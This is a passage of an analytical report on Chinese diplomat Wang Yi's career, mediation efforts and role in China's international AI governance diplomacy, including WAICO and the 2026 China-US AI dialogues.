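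The meeting also scheduled the next party congress for the second half of 2027. Wang will turn 74 that October. Cunningham thought Liu Haixing was the most likely successor at the Commission Office, because he was the only other career diplomat with a high enough party rank and reportedly had Xi's trust. His weakness is that he has never been an ambassador or a vice-minister of foreign affairs.

Wang could also give up the ministry and keep the Commission Office for one more term. The Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, noted in 2025 that this would give the party time to prepare a successor, and that Wang "appears to relish his position of influence". But he would be 79 by the end of that term, and the institute expected only Xi to defy the retirement custom for so long.

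Attention has since moved to Ma Zhaoxu, the vice-minister who runs the ministry's daily business. In July 2026 he spent two days in the United States and met the deputy secretary of state, White House and Pentagon officials, and members of Congress, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Visits the United States* (2026). CNA's *為習近平訪美鋪路 分析：中國副外長馬朝旭前途看好* (2026) reported that some analysts saw the trip as a sign that he might succeed Wang, because Qin and Liu Jianchao had handled similar assignments. What happened to those two makes the precedent somewhat worrying for Ma. He was not on the Central Committee in 2023, so the congress would have to promote him first, and twice for a Politburo seat.

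### Saudi Arabia, Japan and Iran

Wang's biggest success as a mediator came in March 2023, while Qin was minister. Saudi Arabia and Iran had broken off relations in 2016. Their national security chiefs negotiated secretly in Beijing from 6 to 10 March and agreed to reopen embassies within two months. Wang hosted the talks and signed the joint statement for China.

Iraq and Oman had hosted rounds of the Saudi-Iranian talks in 2021 and 2022, before Wang became involved, and those rounds settled a good deal. Xi had also met the Saudi leaders in Riyadh in December 2022 and Iran's president in Beijing in February 2023. Wang credited Xi with leading the effort, and Xi's meetings probably did matter more than anything Wang said in the talks, because they gave both governments a reason to let China take part. Wang's contribution was to get two hostile delegations to sign a text in five days. Qin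 hosted the Saudi and Iranian foreign ministers when they met in Beijing the next month.

He moved in the opposite direction with Japan. He called for better relations in January 2025 and flew to Tokyo for talks that March. Then on 7 November Japan's new prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, the legal condition for Japanese forces to help an ally fight. China's vice-minister Sun Weidong summoned the Japanese ambassador on 13 November. The ministry's announcement said Sun was acting on instructions, wording that usually indicates an order from above. Beijing told its citizens to avoid travelling to Japan and stopped imports of Japanese seafood.

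Wang himself did not comment prominently until 23 November, more than two weeks after Takaichi's remarks. He called her words "shocking" and said that she had crossed a red line and that every country had a duty to prevent the return of Japanese militarism. In December he took the argument to other governments, discussing Japan with Russia's security council secretary, Sergei Shoigu, in Moscow and setting out China's legal case on Taiwan to the German foreign minister in Beijing.

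His background gave him an unusual command of the subject, but the sequence of events suggests that he joined a campaign already under way rather than starting it. Other departments controlled much of the economic pressure. The Ministry of Commerce, for example, restricted exports to Japan of goods with military uses in January 2026. Wang may have recommended all of this privately as director of the Commission Office, but no public evidence shows that he did.

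In the third case, Wang worked by telephone after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, while Washington and Tehran were still negotiating. On 2 March he spoke to the foreign ministers of Iran, Oman and France. He told Iran's Abbas Araghchi that China supported Iran's sovereignty, security and "national dignity", and he called the attack a breach of the UN Charter. The next day he told the Israeli foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, that force could not truly solve problems and asked for an immediate halt.

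On 24 March he rang Araghchi again, this time urging him to seize a "window for peace". Asia Society's *China 5* linked the call to China's interest in keeping oil and gas moving through the Strait of Hormuz. Wang had shifted from supporting Iran to pressing it a little.

He had also offered to broker talks during the shorter war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. He did not publicly promise Iran military help or threaten to penalize its attackers in either war. The fighting did not end on his terms, and in mid-July 2026 Iran was still hitting power and desalination plants in Kuwait in retaliation for American air strikes. A year before the war, Chatham House's *The Chinese foreign minister’s press conference showed Beijing is still reticent* (2025) had found it unclear how China would turn its talk of global leadership into action. Wang's calls in 2026 did little to resolve that doubt.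 The comparison with 2023 is slightly unfair, though, because Saudi Arabia and Iran had both wanted an agreement before they came to Beijing.

### Whose policy is it?

Many scholars see Wang mainly as carrying out policy. Suisheng Zhao, a political scientist, argues in *The Dragon Roars Back* (2023) that a few dominant leaders, including Xi, brought about the major changes in Chinese foreign policy. Swaine likewise credits Xi with redefining the purpose of Chinese diplomacy. Catterall gives Wang a more creative role, saying he shaped a new diplomacy, though one made to match Xi's style.

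The changes of minister in 2022 and 2023 seem to support this view. China's positions on the United States, Russia and Taiwan did not visibly change when Qin arrived or when Wang came back. Ryan Hass, a former White House official for China, predicted in July 2023 that Wang would "ably carry forward" existing policy, and on the whole he did. But this is weak evidence, because Wang held the more powerful job throughout Qin's seven months as minister. One would expect continuity whether Wang was shaping policy or merely passing it on.

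The best public evidence that Wang influenced Xi's foreign policy is a speech from June 2013. Three months into the job, Wang told a forum at Tsinghua University that China was exploring "major-country diplomacy with Chinese characteristics". Xi did not make that idea the centre of his own address until November 2014, and it became the official name for his whole foreign policy. But Xi was already promoting a "new model" of relations between major powers when Wang spoke, and a new minister was unlikely to have announced a doctrine without approval. The speech suggests that Wang had real influence as a subordinate, helping to work out and name Xi's ideas.

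A conversation in Brussels in July 2025 is harder to interpret. According to European officials, Wang told Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, that China did not want Russia to lose in Ukraine because the United States might then turn its full attention to China. In public, China says it is not a party to the war and wants peace. Wang may have decided by himself to be so frank, which would mean he has considerable freedom in dealing with other governments, or Xi may have wanted Europe to hear it, in which case Wang was delivering a message, as he had in Tokyo twenty years earlier.

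His long survival in office is ambiguous in the same way. The party has kept him past the usual age and given him two jobs, which would be strange if he only read out instructions. But it has also lost the two men best placed to replace him, so he may have stayed for lack of a successor. Cunningham doubts that Xi will let another senior leader "cultivate influence indefinitely", which assumes Wang has enough influence for Xi to notice. None of these writers identifies a decision that Wang is known to have changed.

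## How did AI become part of his work, and how much of it does he run?

Wang's ministry came to AI through two older subjects, data and weapons. On 8 September 2020 he announced a Global Initiative on Data Security at a seminar in Beijing. A month earlier the United States had expanded its Clean Network programme, a campaign to keep Chinese companies out of phone networks, app stores and cloud services. Wang's initiative asked governments not to use technology companies to collect data abroad illegally, and asked companies not to build hidden access into their products. None of its commitments dealt with AI systems, but China later responded to American restrictions on AI in the same way, with principles open to every country.

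The ministry's first papers on AI came from its arms-control diplomats. In December 2021 Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, submitted a position paper on military AI to a conference in Geneva on the UN treaty that restricts certain conventional weapons. It called on governments to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. In November 2022 Li submitted a second paper, on AI ethics, which also covered civilian uses and objected to exclusive groups that keep technology from other countries. Wang was minister both times, but he does not seem to have launched either one himself.

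Xi then took over the subject, announcing the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published the text. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, highlights two of the initiative's principles in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. One is respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI. The other is that AI should be a global public good, developed under the UN so that poorer countries don't fall behind.

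From then on the diplomats had a text from the leader to carry out, and Wang became more visible. In March 2024 he said that China would propose a UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building, which means helping developing countries obtain the skills, data, computing power and models they need. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, introduced it, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus on 1 July with more than 140 co-sponsors. The United States supported it, as China had supported an American resolution on safe AI that March. Neither resolution is binding, which made it easier for each country to support the other's.

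On 25 September 2024, at a meeting in New York that China and Zambia co-hosted, Wang announced an action plan to follow the resolution. That December the two countries launched a "group of friends" at the UN to promote AI capacity-building. Wang's own role in AI policy is easiest to see in this area, because his ministry drafted and negotiated the resolution and then wrote the action plan. Even so, the ministry was carrying out a principle that Xi had already announced.

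Premier Li Qiang made the next big proposal on 26 July 2025, when he called for a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Wang's deputy Ma Zhaoxu explained the idea to representatives of more than 30 countries that day, according to Reuters, so the Foreign Ministry was handling the diplomacy from the start.

### What Wang signed in Shanghai

Wang signed the treaty for China on 16 July 2026, with UN Secretary-General António Guterres in attendance, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The treaty makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai and commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter.

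According to SESEC, a Council takes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups. Membership is open to any state. WAICO's three priorities are to train people and widen access to AI in developing countries, match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN's work on AI. The treaty's aims include reducing risks, but none of the three priorities involves inspecting AI systems or setting binding limits on them.

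China is one of the 29 countries counted at the signing, though official and press accounts don't make this clear. SESEC's list of 37 members marks eight as later arrivals, and China is among the other 29. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, counts 12 Asian founders, which matches SESEC's list only if China is included.

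| Region | Joined at the signing, 16 July 2026 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
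| Russia and Europe | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

The list includes no member of the European Union, nor the United States, Japan or India. Germany, South Korea and Qatar, which sent people to Ma's meeting in 2025, are also missing. A Chinese scientific exchange centre cited by SESEC estimates that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population estimate is high, since by the usual figures they have about 3.3 billion people, or 40 per cent of the world total. China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of those people.

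Supporters see WAICO as a place for countries that the big AI powers have ignored. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries", a remark that credits China's strategy more than the organisation. Guterres went further, telling Wang the day after the signing that the UN would support WAICO, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026).

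China can offer these countries powerful AI models, which its companies release for anyone to download. A government that can't afford to build its own model could start from one of these. One such model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), which made it the largest open model in August, according to *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026).

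Sceptics point to the same imbalance. SESEC notes that most members have limited AI capability and compares WAICO to the Belt and Road. If China supplies the models, the training and the headquarters, the other members may end up adopting Chinese standards without voting for them. SESEC leaves open whether this will happen, which seems right because WAICO was still settling its leadership when SESEC wrote.

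Another objection comes from Wang's own words. At his press conference in March 2026, he said that "creating parallel structures outside the U.N." was unpopular and unsustainable, according to the transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Four months later he signed the treaty for WAICO, an AI organisation outside the UN. He defended it to Guterres by saying that one of its three purposes is to help the UN play the main role in AI. Whether WAICO helps the UN or competes with it will depend on things the treaty cannot settle, such as where governments send their money and best officials.

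### What has he said about AI?

Wang's press conference each March shows what the ministry wants to emphasise, and AI has featured in some years but not others. In 2024 he gave a full answer on it. He said AI had to be beneficial, safe and fair, which meant keeping it under human control, making its behaviour easier to explain and predict, and creating an international body under the UN in which all countries had an equal part. He also warned against a "small yard, high fence" in AI, the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a narrow range of technologies.

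In 2025 Wang talked about AI mainly as a national achievement. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek had surprised American investors that January with a cheap and capable model. Wang placed it in a line of successes that began with China's first nuclear weapons and satellite, and he argued that blockades only produced breakthroughs.

Neither Wang nor the reporters mentioned AI at his 2026 press conference, where he took 21 questions in 80 minutes on subjects from Iran to visa-free travel. The closest he came was a promise that the November summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) would promote "digital, smart and green development". This is weak evidence that he neglected AI, since a war had broken out eight days earlier. But a minister who thought of AI as his own subject would probably have mentioned it in a year when he was about to found an organisation for it.

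Wang made his most direct statement on 23 October 2026, when he met John Thornton, a co-chair of the Asia Society's trustees, and the New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman. According to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), Wang told them that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control. He wanted the two countries to guard against risks and discuss "globally applicable rules and standards".

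Little of this was new. Wang had called for human control in 2024, and Xi had done so at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. But the suggestion that two countries should discuss rules for everyone seems to conflict with Wang's answer in March, when an American reporter asked about a "G2" of China and the United States and he rejected the idea that major countries could run the world. The two positions are compatible if Beijing and Washington only prepare proposals and the UN decides on them. Wang's ministry has said something close to this. In September, a reporter asked whether the dialogue with Washington was enough to govern AI globally. The spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should be the main channel and that the bilateral talks were also an important path, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

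### Who makes the rules at home?

Other departments handle most AI policy inside China. The Cyberspace Administration leads on rules for AI services. In July 2023 it and six other bodies issued the main regulation on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. The six included the ministries for science, education, industry and public security, but not the Foreign Ministry. The state planning commission and the industry ministry direct the "AI Plus" programme, which spreads AI through the economy.

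The Ministry of Commerce handles export controls and keeps the list of restricted technologies with the science ministry. In August 2020 the two ministries added recommendation algorithms to the list, which gave Beijing a say over any sale of the video app TikTok. Wang announced his data initiative eleven days later, so diplomats were promoting open principles internationally while commerce officials tightened control over Chinese technology. The Central Military Commission oversees military AI, though diplomats present China's position on it abroad.

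As AI has come up in more of its work, the ministry has named a coordinator for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo. He previously headed its arms-control department and led the Chinese side in nuclear talks with American officials in Washington in November 2023. His background fits the ministry's history with AI, which began with weapons. His title suggests that he coordinates work previously scattered among departments for arms control, international organisations and individual regions, but it doesn't give him authority over regulators.

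A speech Sun Xiaobo gave in Xi'an in August 2026 shows how the ministry presents the division of labour. In *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs* (2026), he cites the 2023 regulation, a safety framework and research on an AI law as proof that China takes risk seriously, and notes reports that some models can attack critical infrastructure. He then lists the UN resolution, the action plan, an "AI Plus" cooperation initiative and WAICO as steps that followed Xi's 2023 initiative. He credits Xi throughout, as Chinese officials routinely do, and doesn't mention Wang.

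The ministry does run the follow-up to its own plan. In September 2026, Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin opened a week of training at Peking University for representatives of 37 countries. He warned that AI could make "the rich richer and the strong stronger" (Global Times, *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value*, 2026). The following month, China released a progress report on the plan at a forum in Xiongan, the new city near Beijing, where Guo invited more countries to join WAICO (People's Daily Online, *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation*, 2026).

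Wang may also influence other departments' positions on AI through the Commission Office, but no published document shows him doing so.

### Who talks to the Americans?

The AI dialogue with the United States best shows how far Wang's control extends, because his ministry led it at first and someone else now does. Xi and President Joe Biden agreed on the talks in November 2023. Wang and Blinken discussed the arrangements in Beijing in April 2024, and the two governments met in Geneva on 14 May. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese side. The science, industry and planning bodies, the Cyberspace Administration and Wang's Commission Office also sent officials. The meeting produced no joint statement, and the governments held no second round before Biden left office.

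AI came up again when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Wang briefed the press on 15 May and answered seven questions on the summit, none of them about AI. He listed eight fields in which the presidents wanted more exchanges, from military relations to tourism, but AI was not among them, as the Chinese foreign ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) shows. Four days later, in answer to a question, Guo told reporters that the presidents had discussed AI and agreed on a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

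The two sides may still have been working out the terms on 15 May, or Beijing may not have decided who would lead. Wang's briefing is slight support for the second explanation, because he described two channels to Washington, a diplomatic one and an economic one with its own negotiating teams.

China's economic team handled AI talks with the United States. On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York for trade talks that also covered AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The Ministry of Commerce, not the Foreign Ministry, later described this as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

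The change was made for a practical reason, which is that Bessent led for the Americans and He Lifeng was already his counterpart. Much of what divides the two countries on AI, such as chips and investment, was also already on the trade agenda. But the change put a vice-premier in charge of talks that a department head from Wang's ministry had led in 2024.

Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the "next round" in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The wording implies that Beijing counted He's talks as the first round. The White House named it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue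 amid AI tensions*. The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Chinese officials have continued to say "AI".

This time Wang did mention AI when he briefed reporters after the visit. He said that the presidents wanted to make good use of the dialogue and prevent the misuse of AI, and that the two countries should draw on their strengths "rather than guard against each other". Wang was explaining an agreement, but He Lifeng had led the working talks on it. Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) gives AI two short paragraphs near the end, after trade, fentanyl and a pair of pandas for the Atlanta zoo.

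Bessent again spoke for the American side before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. On 10 November he said that the two countries would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share methods for testing AI and set up a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Their governments described the results differently. In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination on the security risks of AI and for keeping it under human control, and Trump wanted cooperation on "super intelligence". The American government went further and said both leaders believed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed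 to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side explained how this would work. The position resembles a narrower understanding that Xi and Biden reached in Lima in November 2024, that humans and not AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Wang's part in Shenzhen was mostly at APEC itself. Chen Xu, a former Chinese ambassador to the UN, chaired the forum's meetings of senior officials. Two days before the leaders' meeting closed, he said members had reached an "important consensus" on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). At a press conference on 19 November, Wang praised China's contribution to an APEC statement on digital and emerging technologies, which he said would help members align their work on AI with jobs, public services and digital infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *APEC Shenzhen meeting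 new peak in Asia-Pacific economic cooperation* (2026). APEC works by consensus and its statements don't bind its members.
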